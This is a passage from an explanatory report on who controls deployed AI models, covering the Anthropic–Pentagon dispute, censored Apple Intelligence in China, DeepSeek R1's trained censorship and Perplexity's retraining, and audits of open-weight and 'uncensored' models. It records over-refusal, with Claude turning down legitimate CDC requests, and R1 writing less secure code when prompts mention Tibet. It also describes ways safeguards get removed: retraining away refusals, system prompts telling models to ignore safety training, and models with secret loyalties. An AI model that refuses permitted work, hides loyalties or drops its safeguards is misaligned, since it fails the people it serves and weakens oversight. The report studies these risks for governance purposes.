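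Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. Unless it does so again or the Supreme Court steps in, the department can keep Claude out of its supply chain despite Lin's ruling.

### Restrictions that stay in the weights

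Anthropic claimed that it had no kill switch, and the D.C. Circuit found that the company's restrictions could block government work. Both are plausible, because training changes a model's weights and the customer receives those weights. Anthropic has trained Claude to refuse to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. It also trains Claude on a written constitution, whose principles include respect for privacy and political freedom. A model with this training may refuse a request even on a classified server that Anthropic's staff have never seen.

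A supplier can therefore influence a system it cannot audit, but only imprecisely, because it has to train the model before it knows what the customer will ask. If somebody asks Claude to track a group of mobile phones, for example, the request might come from a team trying to rescue hostages or from an agency watching protesters, and Claude may be unable to distinguish the two.

If Claude refused to help the rescuers, Anthropic would learn of the mistake only if someone reported it. Anthropic could then train a better model, but the department would have to test and install it. If Claude helped watch the protesters, Anthropic might never find out.

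The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were easier to fix. The agency was using the commercial version of Claude, which turned down some of its requests in 2025. When Anthropic heard about this, it worked with the government and its partners to solve the problem. The California record contains no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result.

Training can also remove restrictions. According to Anthropic, Claude Gov handles classified material that the commercial model might refuse to work with. If its contract and cloud provider allowed it, a customer that holds the weights could in principle retrain the model to remove other refusals, as people do with open-weight models.

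The D.C. Circuit's reasoning about built-in restrictions could also apply to OpenAI. OpenAI refuses to supply models without safety training, and its classifiers give it a second way to block requests. The Pentagon may have been more comfortable with OpenAI because it accepted "all lawful purposes", but the published clauses leave open what happens if OpenAI's safety stack blocks a lawful request. OpenAI seems to have a more practical veto than Anthropic did.

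### Do autonomous weapons need edge deployment?

OpenAI says that its agreement could not lead to fully autonomous weapons, because these "would require edge deployment". There is a reasonable argument for this, since an enemy can jam a drone's radio, and a drone that depends on a distant server could not then choose a target. Delay also matters. A drone flying at 30 metres a second travels 60 metres while it waits two seconds for a cloud model to answer. A weapon that has to hunt moving targets without a reliable connection does need its own computer.

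A weapon is autonomous if no human decides whether it attacks, wherever the computer is. A cloud model could analyse video from a drone, classify a parked lorry as a legitimate target, and send the lorry's coordinates to a missile with ordinary guidance. A delay of two seconds would hardly matter, and the missile might not need a connection after launch.

The D.C. Circuit similarly wrote that Claude could be deployed so that it "independently identifies and classifies an object as a military target", decides that the conditions for an attack are met and launches a strike. This description doesn't require the model to be inside the weapon. Claude Gov ran on cloud servers, and Anthropic would have had little need to ban its use in autonomous weapons if cloud deployment already ruled that out.

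A cloud model could also contribute to an autonomous weapon without controlling it, for example by writing targeting software that engineers then install on a drone. OpenAI's classifiers might notice the request for the software, but OpenAI would not see the drone in use. And a military could keep a human in the process who did very little, as Israel's military reportedly did with Lavender. A cloud model could then recommend targets without powering a "fully autonomous" weapon, so OpenAI's claim about edge deployment would not apply.

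Besides cloud-only deployment, OpenAI points to its safety stack, its staff, the contract and existing law. If somebody connected one of its models to a missile launcher, the targeting requests would pass through a system that OpenAI runs, giving it a chance to notice that Anthropic did not have with Claude Gov. In another passage, OpenAI makes a weaker claim that is easier to defend, that edge devices are where "there could be a possibility" of use in autonomous lethal weapons. Cloud-only deployment rules out some autonomous weapons and might expose others, but it does not prevent them all.

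### Whose control would be capture?

The department and Anthropic each thought the other might misuse its control over the model, which would be capture in either case. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions that belong to an elected government. Amodei accepted that the government makes those decisions, but feared that it could use AI against the citizens it is supposed to serve.

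Neither side showed that capture had happened. Lin found no basis for suspecting that Anthropic would sabotage Claude. Anthropic acknowledged in its brief that Hegseth had never said he intended to use Claude for autonomous warfare or domestic mass surveillance. He may just have wanted to decide for himself what was lawful.

An action is closer to capture when the other side cannot refuse. A supplier that openly declines some kinds of work leaves its customer free to go elsewhere, especially if the customer already buys from several suppliers, whereas a supplier that secretly altered a model would not. A government that chooses another supplier likewise leaves the first one free to keep its principles. Hegseth went further when he threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions and told every military contractor to stop doing business with it. Those steps came closer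 to capture than anything Anthropic is known to have done. Hegseth never carried out the threat of compulsion, and Lin held that Hegseth's order to contractors exceeded his powers. The D.C. Circuit upheld the narrower exclusion of Claude from the department's supply chain.

Under Anthropic's arrangement, only the Pentagon and its contractors could audit how the Pentagon used Claude. OpenAI's arrangement adds OpenAI as a second observer, but the Pentagon pays OpenAI, and OpenAI's cleared staff cannot freely discuss classified work. OpenAI says it can end the contract if it finds a breach, but it could not then see what the Pentagon did next with another company's model.

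## Does running a model on a device protect it from capture?

Running a model on a device protects it from anyone who takes over a distant server, but not from a party that shaped the model before it reached the device or can change it afterwards. The Pentagon could at least test each version of Claude before installing it, while most phone owners install whatever the vendor sends without testing it.

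### Apple Intelligence in China

Apple Intelligence is a set of AI features for Apple's devices, such as rewriting text, translating calls and removing strangers from photographs. Apple launched it outside China in 2024. Companies in China need approval from the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before they offer generative AI to the public.

In February 2025, Bloomberg described how Apple planned to get that approval. According to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Plan for China Detailed in New Report*, which summarised the story, the Chinese company Alibaba was building software that would run on the device and censor the output of Apple's models as the government required, without users knowing. Bloomberg also reported, according to AppleInsider's *Alibaba to manipulate Apple Intelligence output in China for censorship*, that Apple Intelligence would switch off whenever an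 update was available, so that nobody could keep using an outdated filter. 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence could be about to launch in China* cited unnamed sources who said that the government could request changes through Alibaba.

The test that Chinese models must pass helps explain the switch-off rule. Citing the *Wall Street Journal*, 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence will be tested with 2,000 questions it must not answer* (2025) reported that companies test a model with 2,000 questions before launch. The model must refuse at least 95% of the prompts designed to draw out subversive or discriminatory replies. The regulations call for new questions at least once a month, so a model that nobody could update would soon be out of date.

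Apple can withdraw an AI feature within hours from phones that belong to their users. In March 2026, some owners of Chinese iPhones found that they could turn on Apple Intelligence, which had not yet been approved. Mark Gurman of Bloomberg wrote that Apple had launched it in error and "pulled it offline", according to MacTech (2026). City News Service reported that Apple blamed a software glitch that it had quickly fixed.

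The regulator put Apple's service on its public list of registered providers in July 2026. Alibaba confirmed that its Qwen models would be part of the service, as Tolomia (2026) reported in *Apple Intelligence wins China approval, with Alibaba's AI model powering the rollout*. In August, Reuters reported that Apple had trained its own model for China with Alibaba's help. Apple became the first foreign company allowed to offer its own model there, according to MacRumors' *Apple Trained Own AI Model for China Market With Help From Alibaba*.

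Code in a test version of Apple's phone software gave some support to the 2025 reports. TechNode's *iOS 27 Beta Code Points to China-Specific Apple Intelligence Setup* (2026) described text in the code about a local company's required "security mechanism", which the phone would download and update automatically. The code did not name the company.

Apple announced Apple Intelligence for mainland China at the end of October. Apple's own model, customised for that market, handles tasks such as photo editing and translation on the phone, and Qwen handles harder requests in the cloud, according to the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, in *刚刚，国行 Apple 智能官宣，但满血 SiriAI 还得等* (2026). Developers have had a test version since 4 November. On 2 December, the public launch was still scheduled for that month, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release*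 (2026).

| Claim | Basis | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company's filter runs on the phone | Bloomberg's sources; Apple's test code | The code supports it but does not name Alibaba |
| Apple Intelligence switches off when an update is available | Bloomberg's sources | Unconfirmed |
| The government can request changes through Alibaba | Unnamed sources | Unconfirmed |
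| The regulator approved the service | The regulator's list | Confirmed |
| Apple made its own model for China | Reuters' sources, then Apple's announcement | Confirmed, though Alibaba's help with training rests on the sources |
| The service has launched | Apple's announcement | In testing, with a public launch due in December |

Whether this arrangement is capture depends, as before, on whom the assistant should serve. The Chinese government uses publicly known legal powers, and Apple could have stayed out of the market. But if the filter works as Bloomberg described, a user who asks about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square gets an answer that suits the state, on the user's own phone. There is still little public evidence of how the released version will behave. In *实测 iPhone 国行 AI* (2026), 爱范儿's reviewers tried the test version by asking for a holiday plan and editing photographs,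 and reported no political questions.

### Control through updates

An iPhone update reaches the phone in a few steps:

1. Apple builds a new version of the software and signs it cryptographically.
2. The phone downloads the file and rejects it if the signature is not Apple's.
3. The phone asks Apple's servers to authorise that version for that particular device.
4. The phone installs the new version over the old one.

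Apple usually stops authorising an old version soon after releasing a new one, so owners normally cannot go back after installing an update. They also normally cannot substitute a version written by somebody else. Their only way to reject an update is to decline it, and under the reported switch-off rule, anyone who kept the old filter would lose the AI features.

Companies can also deliver model files separately from the rest of the software. Chinese users have to download up to 7 gigabytes of data before Apple Intelligence will work, according to PChome's *国行版苹果智能更新上线 需预留7GB存储空间* (2026). Whoever chooses the contents of that download determines what the model will do on every phone that receives it.

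Counterpoint Research estimates that people in China use about 95 million iPhones capable of running Apple Intelligence. These phones all get their models from one vendor, so someone trying to capture them needs to control or compel only Apple, or perhaps the supplier of the filter. The Chinese government also has to approve later updates to the models, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026). It can therefore block improvements as well as demand restrictions.

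爱范儿 reports that a phone bought in mainland China keeps the Chinese version when its owner travels abroad. A central server could instead go by the owner's location and treat a visitor to Paris as a user in France.

Local processing still gives the user some privacy. According to Apple's test code, requests to the on-device model would go neither to Apple nor to the company that supplies the security mechanism. If that is true, the government could shape the answers without learning who had asked the questions. Users would then have more privacy than with a chatbot whose operator stores every conversation, though a software update could remove that protection.

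Requests to Qwen lack even this protection, because they leave the phone. Alibaba can replace the models on its servers without any change to the phone. Siri, Apple's voice assistant, asks for consent before sending them. When reviewers at 爱范儿 refused, Siri did not answer the question.

An owner who gives up updates to escape the vendor's control also gives up repairs to security flaws, which Apple sends through the same channel. Without those repairs, the phone becomes easier for a thief or a spy to break into, and they may take control of it.

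The developer of an open-weight model cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. A court or government that wanted to withdraw OpenAI's gpt-oss would have to find and compel each person who has a copy.

People can lose this protection without noticing if the program that runs the model fetches whatever version its maker has labelled the latest. A careful user can record the file's hash, keep a copy on a separate disk and run the model on a computer with no internet connection. Few people will do all that, but enough copies may survive for others to recover the original.

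The same permanence prevents repairs, as OpenAI warned when it published gpt-oss.

### DeepSeek R1 and capture before release

Nobody can change a downloaded model remotely, but whoever trained it has already decided how it behaves. In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model that writes out its working before it answers.

*Here's How DeepSeek Censorship Actually Works* (Yang, Wired, 2025) describes two layers of censorship in DeepSeek's own app for R1. Software around the model sometimes deleted a partly written answer to a sensitive question and replaced it with a refusal. People who ran the weights elsewhere avoided this. But DeepSeek had also trained the model to avoid certain subjects or repeat the Chinese government's position on them, and running the weights elsewhere did not remove that training.

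Promptfoo, an American company that makes tools for testing models, sent R1 1,360 prompts about subjects that are sensitive in China, such as Taiwan, Tibet and the Tiananmen killings. R1 refused about 85% of them, often with a long nationalistic statement and no reasoning beforehand. Promptfoo could get past many of the refusals by removing the words that referred to China. *R1dacted* (Naseh et al., 2025) collected prompts that R1 censored and other models answered, and studied this censorship in copies of R1 running outside DeepSeek's servers.

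The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) carried out a broader test for its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025). It ran downloaded weights on its own servers and checked whether answers repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of these claims as the American models in the comparison. The exact ratio deserves some caution, because CAISI belongs to a government that wants American companies to beat Chinese ones, and deciding which claims were misleading required judgement. The general finding agrees with the independent tests.

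Political training can affect work that has nothing to do with politics. CrowdStrike, an American security company, asked the downloaded R1 to write computer programs and varied the description of the customer. R1's code had serious security flaws 19% of the time when the prompt contained no political details, and 27% of the time when the prompt described an industrial control system in Tibet. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write programs for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, sometimes after planning the whole program in its reasoning. CrowdStrike did not think DeepSeek had deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggested the flaws might be a side effect of training the model to follow the party's values.

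If CrowdStrike is right, a developer can unknowingly pass on a political influence. Every copy of the model carries the flaw, including one on an offline laptop in a country with no ties to China.

Perplexity, an American company that sells an AI search service, set out to remove the censorship. In February 2025 it published an altered version of the weights called R1 1776, after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. Perplexity's announcement describes the method:

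1. Human experts listed about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors.
2. Perplexity used the list to build a classifier that recognised questions about those topics in several languages.
3. It searched its users' questions, with their permission, and collected 40,000 that the classifier picked out.
4. It assembled factual answers to these questions, with reasoning.
5. It trained R1 further on the questions and answers.

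Perplexity then tested the resulting model, R1 1776, on more than 1,000 sensitive questions and found that it answered them, with almost no loss of ability in mathematics and reasoning. Anyone else could download the corrected weights without repeating the work, and DeepSeek could not stop them. Users of Apple's Chinese model could not correct it in this way, because the phone would reject the altered file.

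The correction did not hold in every version of the model. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes an automatic method for finding subjects that a model refuses to discuss. The researchers applied it to a smaller version of R1 1776 with 70 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. The full-precision version resisted censorship, but refusals in line with the party's position returned when they quantised it to use less memory. People with ordinary computers usually have to run quantised models, so they were the most likely to get some of the old behaviour.

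Removing refusals is also easier than restoring missing knowledge. Slashdot's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report on rules that require Chinese companies to train chatbots on data filtered for politically sensitive content. If an event was filtered out of a model's training data, removing the model's refusals may only produce confident mistakes about it, and someone has to supply the missing facts.

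R1 was a comparatively easy case because people knew which subjects to check, and Perplexity could begin with a list of 300. Nobody would have such a list for a model with a secret loyalty, like the ones Lamerton and Roger made, and a user could run such a model at home for years and treat its advice as independent. Anyone who replaces R1 with R1 1776 still has to trust Perplexity's judgement about which answers are factual.

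### The suppliers of a local model

A person who runs a model at home still depends on several organisations that supply other people as well.

**The developer** decides whether to release new versions and on what terms. Meta, for example, did not license some of its Llama models to people and companies based in the European Union.

The download hub controls which files are easy to find. In June 2022, Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from an offensive internet forum. People who already had the file could still use and share it. A hacker who controlled the hub could do more harm by replacing a popular model with an altered copy. Users can detect the switch by comparing the file's hash with one the developer published elsewhere, but this does not help if the developer's original was already compromised.

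The operating system's maker can stop the program that runs the model. Apple can remove such a program from its iPhone app store. On a Mac, it can cancel the certificate that identifies the program's developer, and the computer will then normally refuse to open the program. A compromised operating system could also copy everything the user typed, however private the model was. Using Linux, which many organisations maintain and anyone can modify, reduces dependence on one vendor.

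**The chip maker** can restrict what its hardware does after sale. In 2021, Nvidia released a graphics card, the RTX 3060, that detected the mining of Ethereum's currency and roughly halved its speed, because Nvidia wanted to leave more cards for gamers. Nvidia soon removed the limit by mistake in a test version of its driver software. No similar limit now stops people from running AI models on their own graphics cards, but the mining limit shows that a manufacturer can discourage one kind of computing on hardware it has sold.

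These suppliers differ in how quickly they could do harm. The maker of an operating system with automatic updates could block a program on millions of machines in a day. If a developer stopped publishing models, nothing would break at first, and users would fall behind slowly. Someone who wanted protection from capture would therefore worry about the operating system before the model's country of origin.

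American politicians have focused on the developer. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two committees in the House of Representatives published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The Record summarised it in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs found that startups and large companies were adopting the models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. Their examples included Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, a programming tool.

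The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models as an alternative.

The tests of R1 support part of this concern, since a company that uses a model to write software should care whether a mention of Tibet makes the code less secure. But if Airbnb runs the weights itself and the surrounding software is sound, a Chinese developer cannot switch off Airbnb's copy or read what it processes. In that respect, a Chinese open-weight model gives its maker less power over the customer than an American model available only through its maker's servers.

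A company that runs a model on its own devices still depends on the developer for the next version. It may build its products around one family of models, train its staff on it and then find that the developer has stopped publishing or has started to slant the answers. It can keep using the old weights while it looks for another supplier, which it might not be able to do with a cloud service. American open models would give companies another choice, though an American government or developer could also influence a model before release.

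### How much capability resists capture?

A private copy of a model is of limited use if it cannot do the tasks its user needs. Two gaps determine how capable it can be, and people often treat them as one.

The first is the gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones, which is a matter of months. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind on average. According to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the leading open-weight model on the independent tester Artificial Analysis's index as of 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot had published its weights a month earlier.

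The other gap is between the models that run in data centres and those that run on hardware people own. Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, estimated in July 2026 that this gap is years long. Anyone can download the strongest open-weight model, but few people have a computer that can run it.

Memory is the main obstacle. A model's weights occupy roughly P × b / 8 gigabytes, where P is the number of parameters in billions and b is the number of bits per parameter. Developers often train with 16 bits per parameter. Quantising to four bits cuts the memory to a quarter, usually with some loss of quality. The table applies the formula to several models at four bits.

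| Model | Parameters | Memory for the weights | Hardware that could hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's AFM Core | 3 billion | 1.5 GB | A recent phone |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | 10.5 GB | A laptop with 16 GB |
| QwQ-32B, from Alibaba | 32.5 billion | 16 GB | A gaming card with 24 GB |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 59 GB | A data-centre card with 80 GB |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 336 GB | A desktop with 512 GB, or a server with several cards |
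| Kimi K2, from Moonshot | 1 trillion | 500 GB | A server with several cards |

The computer also needs memory for the text it is processing, so the real requirements are higher. In 2025, Apple sold a desktop with 512 gigabytes of memory for about $9,500. It could run a quantised R1, but slowly. The weights alone of Kimi K2, which Moonshot released the same year, would have filled almost all of that memory. Kimi K3.1 Pro is unlikely to fit on a gaming card.

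These figures fit Brundage's estimate, but small models have also improved quickly. In *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (August 2025), Epoch AI compared the best models of any kind with open-weight models that could run on a single top gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes of memory and then cost about $2,500. On several benchmarks, the small models matched what the best models had scored six to twelve months earlier.

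Alibaba released QwQ-32B, for example, in March 2025, two months after R1 came out, and reported similar scores in mathematics and programming. QwQ-32B needs about a twentieth of R1's memory, by the formula above.

Epoch measured something narrower than the time until a home computer can do the same work as a data centre, so its finding need not conflict with Brundage's estimate. Its analysts warned that developers may tune small models to particular benchmarks, which would make the lag in real use longer. A small model can also store fewer facts, which matters more for questions about obscure laws than for algebra. A benchmark measures one copy of a model, while a data centre can run thousands of copies together or let one work on a problem for days.

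The hardware in Epoch's comparison was also far better than most people's. A phone has much less memory than an RTX 5090 and has to save its battery. Even the larger of the two models Apple runs on its devices has only 20 billion parameters and uses just some of them at a time, according to Counterpoint Research. A model on a gaming computer may be about a year behind on a given test, but phone models are further behind and are usually chosen by the vendor. Brundage's estimate of years seems more realistic for the full range of work a data centre can do.

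How much the delay matters depends on what the captor does. Private copies preserve people's ability to read, write and check things for themselves better than they preserve a balance of power. If a government made every large chatbot favour one party before an election, a year-old model on a gaming graphics card could still summarise the parties' manifestos, and thousands of people could compare its answers with the chatbots'. But if the captor used the newest models to break into its opponents' computers, defenders with year-old models would be at a serious disadvantage.

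A model can also run on an institution's own server, instead of a phone or somebody else's data centre. A university, newspaper or town council can afford a server that runs a model the size of R1, and can keep the weights whatever the developer does later. Users would have to trust whoever manages the server, but anyone trying to capture these systems would have to take over many servers separately.

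All of this relies on developers continuing to publish strong models. If they stopped, existing copies would still work, and people could retrain them and build better software around them. But closed models would keep improving, and their lead, now a few months, would grow until someone released a replacement.

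## What can be audited when users run models themselves?

When people run open-weight models on their own machines, outsiders can study the models more thoroughly than they could a hosted service, but can no longer see how people use them. The developer can no longer ban a user, repair every copy or withdraw the model.

### Testing a downloaded model

An auditor who tests a hosted model cannot be sure that the operator won't change it halfway through. With downloaded weights, the auditor knows that the same file produced every answer. A sceptic can get the same file, compare its hash and repeat the test years later. Neither needs the developer's permission, and a developer that recognises the test questions cannot switch to a better-behaved model.

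Many people modify open-weight models so that they stop refusing harmful requests, then share the results on Hugging Face. Bahrad Sokhansanj, a researcher at Drexel University, audited some of these models for *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) to find out how well the modifications worked. He downloaded 20 modified models from the main model families and five unmodified ones, and gave each 50 unsafe prompts, including requests for election disinformation and help with crimes. On average, the modified models complied with 80.0% of the prompts and the unmodified ones with 19.2%.

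He could not have done this without downloadable weights, because hardly anyone offers modified models as a service. He found only one modified model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models.

GPT-5 graded the replies. In a sample of 300, its judgement of whether the model had complied differed from Sokhansanj's only once. He published the prompts, replies and code, so anyone can rerun the test. However, he counted nonsensical replies and crashes as refusals, which makes some models look safer than they are.

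Downloadable weights also let an auditor test a model separately from the filters around it. In an audit for Anzen Research, Agarwal (2026) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on the official service, with the provider's filter active and the model's reasoning on, and tested the official weights on another company's servers, with no provider filter and reasoning off. The results differed materially, so a single safety score for "Kimi K3" would mean little. Because Agarwal changed the filter and the reasoning together, it is hard to know which mattered more, but anyone with the weights could test the model with reasoning on and no filter.

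Auditors who can run a model themselves still have to choose the right tests. CAISI found that an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic, according to its parent agency, NIST. An auditor who tested it only in English would have missed most of the censorship.

Attackers can also study the weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they may be able to use an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models without probing those models directly, which the providers could notice.

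### What the developer can no longer see or do

The companies behind open-weight models do not know how people are using them, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). Much of the evidence comes from users' own accounts. For example, someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research explosives for an attack in the United States. Michigan Public also describes legitimate uses of modified models, such as cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks. Such anecdotes cannot show how common either kind of use is.

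The police can still investigate a crime committed with a local model by seizing a suspect's computer, where the program that ran the model may have saved the conversations. But they need a suspect first, whereas a provider's monitoring can flag an account that nobody suspected.

Download records don't reliably show who has a model. Hugging Face does not publish who downloads a model. Some developers make people log in before downloading, but copies that third parties upload often have no such requirement.

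If a developer publishes a corrected version of its model, people who modified the old one would have to redo their changes, which gives them a reason not to switch.

### Scanning the internet for local models

Ollama, a program people use to run models at home, normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on. The owner can open it to the whole internet by changing one setting, and anyone who scans for it can then find it. The security organisations SentinelLABS and Censys scanned for such machines over 293 days and published the results in SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* in January 2026.

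The scans found 175,108 machines running open servers in 130 countries. A little over 30% were in China, according to The Hacker News (2026). The scans detected 36% of the machines only once. About 23,000 machines, or 13%, appeared more than 100 times and accounted for three quarters of all sightings. The figure of 23,000 is a better guide than the total to how many people were running an open server steadily.

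The scanners could see which models a machine offered and some of its settings. At least 201 machines used a standard system prompt with an instruction to ignore safety training. The number of machines set up to bypass safety training is probably higher, because the scanners could read only some prompts, and a model with modified weights needs no such instruction. Nearly half of the machines advertised that their models could use tools, for instance to run code or control other software.

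A careless owner may leave a model run at home open to any stranger who finds it. The stranger could use it to write spam at the owner's expense or, if the model has access to the owner's files, give it orders. The stranger has to find and misuse each machine separately, though a program could do that quickly.

The scan could not show what people asked the models. The scanners also could not classify the network behind 16% to 19% of the machines, depending on the method. They found only exposed machines, so they missed anyone who kept Ollama's default setting, presumably most of its users, and anyone using an offline laptop. The owners of exposed machines may also be unusual, since they had either made a mistake or wanted to share their model. The figure of 175,108 is therefore not a reliable estimate of how many people run AI locally.

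About a third of the machines were on the servers of the largest cloud companies rather than at the edge, and another third were on telecom and home networks.

The machines ran much the same software. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2 were the three most common model families by every measure, and 48% of machines used the same compressed format. SentinelLABS calls this a "governance inversion", because responsibility is spread across thousands of owners who all depend on a few developers. A flaw in the shared format could expose nearly half of the machines. But auditors can cover a large share of local use by testing a few model families, provided that people run them unmodified.

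### Counting modified models

Two studies have counted the modified models that people share on Hugging Face. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* includes a count as well as the tests on 20 models. The security company 10a Labs (2026) made a later count in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* and distinguished original modified models from repackaged copies, which other people compress to run on ordinary computers.

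| | *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Up to 9 September 2025 | January 2024 to early March 2026 |
| How it found models | Keywords in names, tags and descriptions | Keywords, plus everything published by known accounts |
| What it counted | 8,608 repositories (pages that each usually hold one model) | 3,471 original modified models and 8,164 repackaged copies |
| Downloads | 43.1 million | Not measured |
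| Main weakness | Keywords such as "roleplay" may pick up models that still have their safeguards | An AI model sorted the results, and nobody measured its accuracy |

The 43.1 million downloads are not much more than the 38.4 million for a single popular unmodified model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Download counts also don't show how many people use the models. Someone who runs a model on a new rented server each day may download it each time, while a copy shared on a memory stick isn't counted. Hugging Face had no download figures for nearly a tenth of the repositories.

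The supply of modified models is growing quickly. 10a Labs found about 89 new originals a month before a tool that automates the work was released in late 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. The modified models also seem to do what their makers intend. A counter-terrorism benchmark described in CTC Sentinel (2026) found almost no guardrails on one common type.

10a Labs argues that models survive removal from Hugging Face because other accounts and websites carry copies. Three accounts published 52% of the repackaged copies, and one of them has since disappeared from the site. Hugging Face could still make modified models harder for a beginner to find by acting against the largest repackagers.

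10a Labs also looked for software built on modified models. It found 1,643 such programs on GitHub and classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for purposes such as hacking or fraud. The rest could serve good or bad purposes. This is probably the closest public data comes to an audit of use, but a count of programs doesn't show how many people use them.

Some people who modify models do it because they fear capture. The developer of one tool for removing safeguards told NPR that if only the powerful had unrestricted models, the existing power structure would be locked in forever. Powerful organisations can build their own models without safeguards. But his tool also lets people planning fraud or violence remove safeguards, and neither he nor anyone else can see who they are.

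### Rules that assume a provider

*Local AI Governance* (Sokhansanj, 2025) reviews why existing safeguards and laws work badly for local AI. When users download a model, the only provider safeguard that comes with it is its training to refuse requests, and users can undo that training. In 2024, researchers removed nearly all the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200.

Sokhansanj also tried a few prompts on hosted and local models in May 2025. Nearly all the hosted models refused to write election disinformation, while local models generally complied. Local models mostly refused a request for violent political content, but one modified model gave instructions for attacks. He didn't intend this as a rigorous test, but it fits his later results.

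Laws have a similar weakness because they depend on an identifiable organisation controlling access to the model. The European Union and China both require labels on some AI-generated content, but a person running a model at home can remove the label. China can block foreign chatbots at its border, but someone only has to bring a model into the country once, perhaps on a memory stick. Many developers forbid misuse in their licences, but courts may decide that copyright doesn't cover weights. Developers also usually enforce their terms by closing the user's account, and a local user doesn't have one.

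Governments could enforce such rules on private users only by monitoring personal computers. Sokhansanj considers that impractical and a violation of individual rights. His review makes six proposals instead:

- Open-source developers and professions such as journalism agree on voluntary standards for labelling AI-generated content.
- Users run models inside optional "ethical runtime environments", which check the model for tampering and enforce limits that the user chooses.
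- Open-source communities watch public projects for signs of danger.
- Many bodies share the work of governance, from national regulators to labour unions.
- People who build, use or are affected by AI help to write the rules.
- Developers who act responsibly receive some legal protection from liability.

Most of these proposals would help people who already want to behave well. A therapist could use a runtime environment to block replies that might harm a vulnerable patient, but a fraudster would switch it off. The check for tampering would protect the therapist against anyone who replaced the model with an altered copy. Watching public projects doesn't require anyone's cooperation, and both counts of modified models show that it is feasible, but it doesn't reveal what people do in private. Sokhansanj presents the proposals as a starting point.

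### What the EU AI Act still requires

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places duties on developers even when they publish their models' weights. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to write technical documentation, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. The Act waives most of the documentation for models under a free and open-source licence, but still requires the copyright policy and the summary.

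The waiver does not apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, and must reduce any serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Reporting is hard when the model is open-weight, because the developer may never hear of an incident on somebody else's computer.

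People who modify a model are mostly exempt from these duties. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in 2025, they generally take on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that computing power.

The Act also regulates organisations that use AI, and their duties depend on what they use it for, regardless of where the model runs. A company that uses a model to screen job applicants is using a high-risk system, so it must arrange human oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of them to as late as December 2027.

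A person who uses a model for purely private purposes has none of these duties, so the Act requires something like a use audit from an employer but not from somebody at home. Even where duties exist, regulators can only inspect systems they know about, and Sokhansanj thinks they probably wouldn't know about a local model derived from one developed outside the EU.

### Testing and filtering before release

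A developer cannot correct copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so it has to find problems before it publishes the weights. Ordinary tests are not enough, because users can retrain the model afterwards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends studying how much harm a model could do if someone retrained it for misuse. OpenAI did this before it published gpt-oss and concluded that even a retrained version did not reach the company's threshold for high risk in biology or hacking.

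A developer can also keep dangerous material out of the training data. Users can remove a model's refusals fairly easily, but to restore missing knowledge they must find the material and train the model on it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), some evidence suggests that such filtering prevents misuse more robustly, though methods for making open-weight models safe remain immature overall.

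Moonshot noticed that Kimi K3.1 Pro was getting better at hacking as training continued, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The company removed security-related material from two stages of training but kept general programming tasks. It then tested how well the model could exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program.

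A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of these tasks, and the version Moonshot released solved 81.0%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Filtering prevented about a sixth of the increase that would otherwise have occurred (9.5 of 57.2 percentage points).

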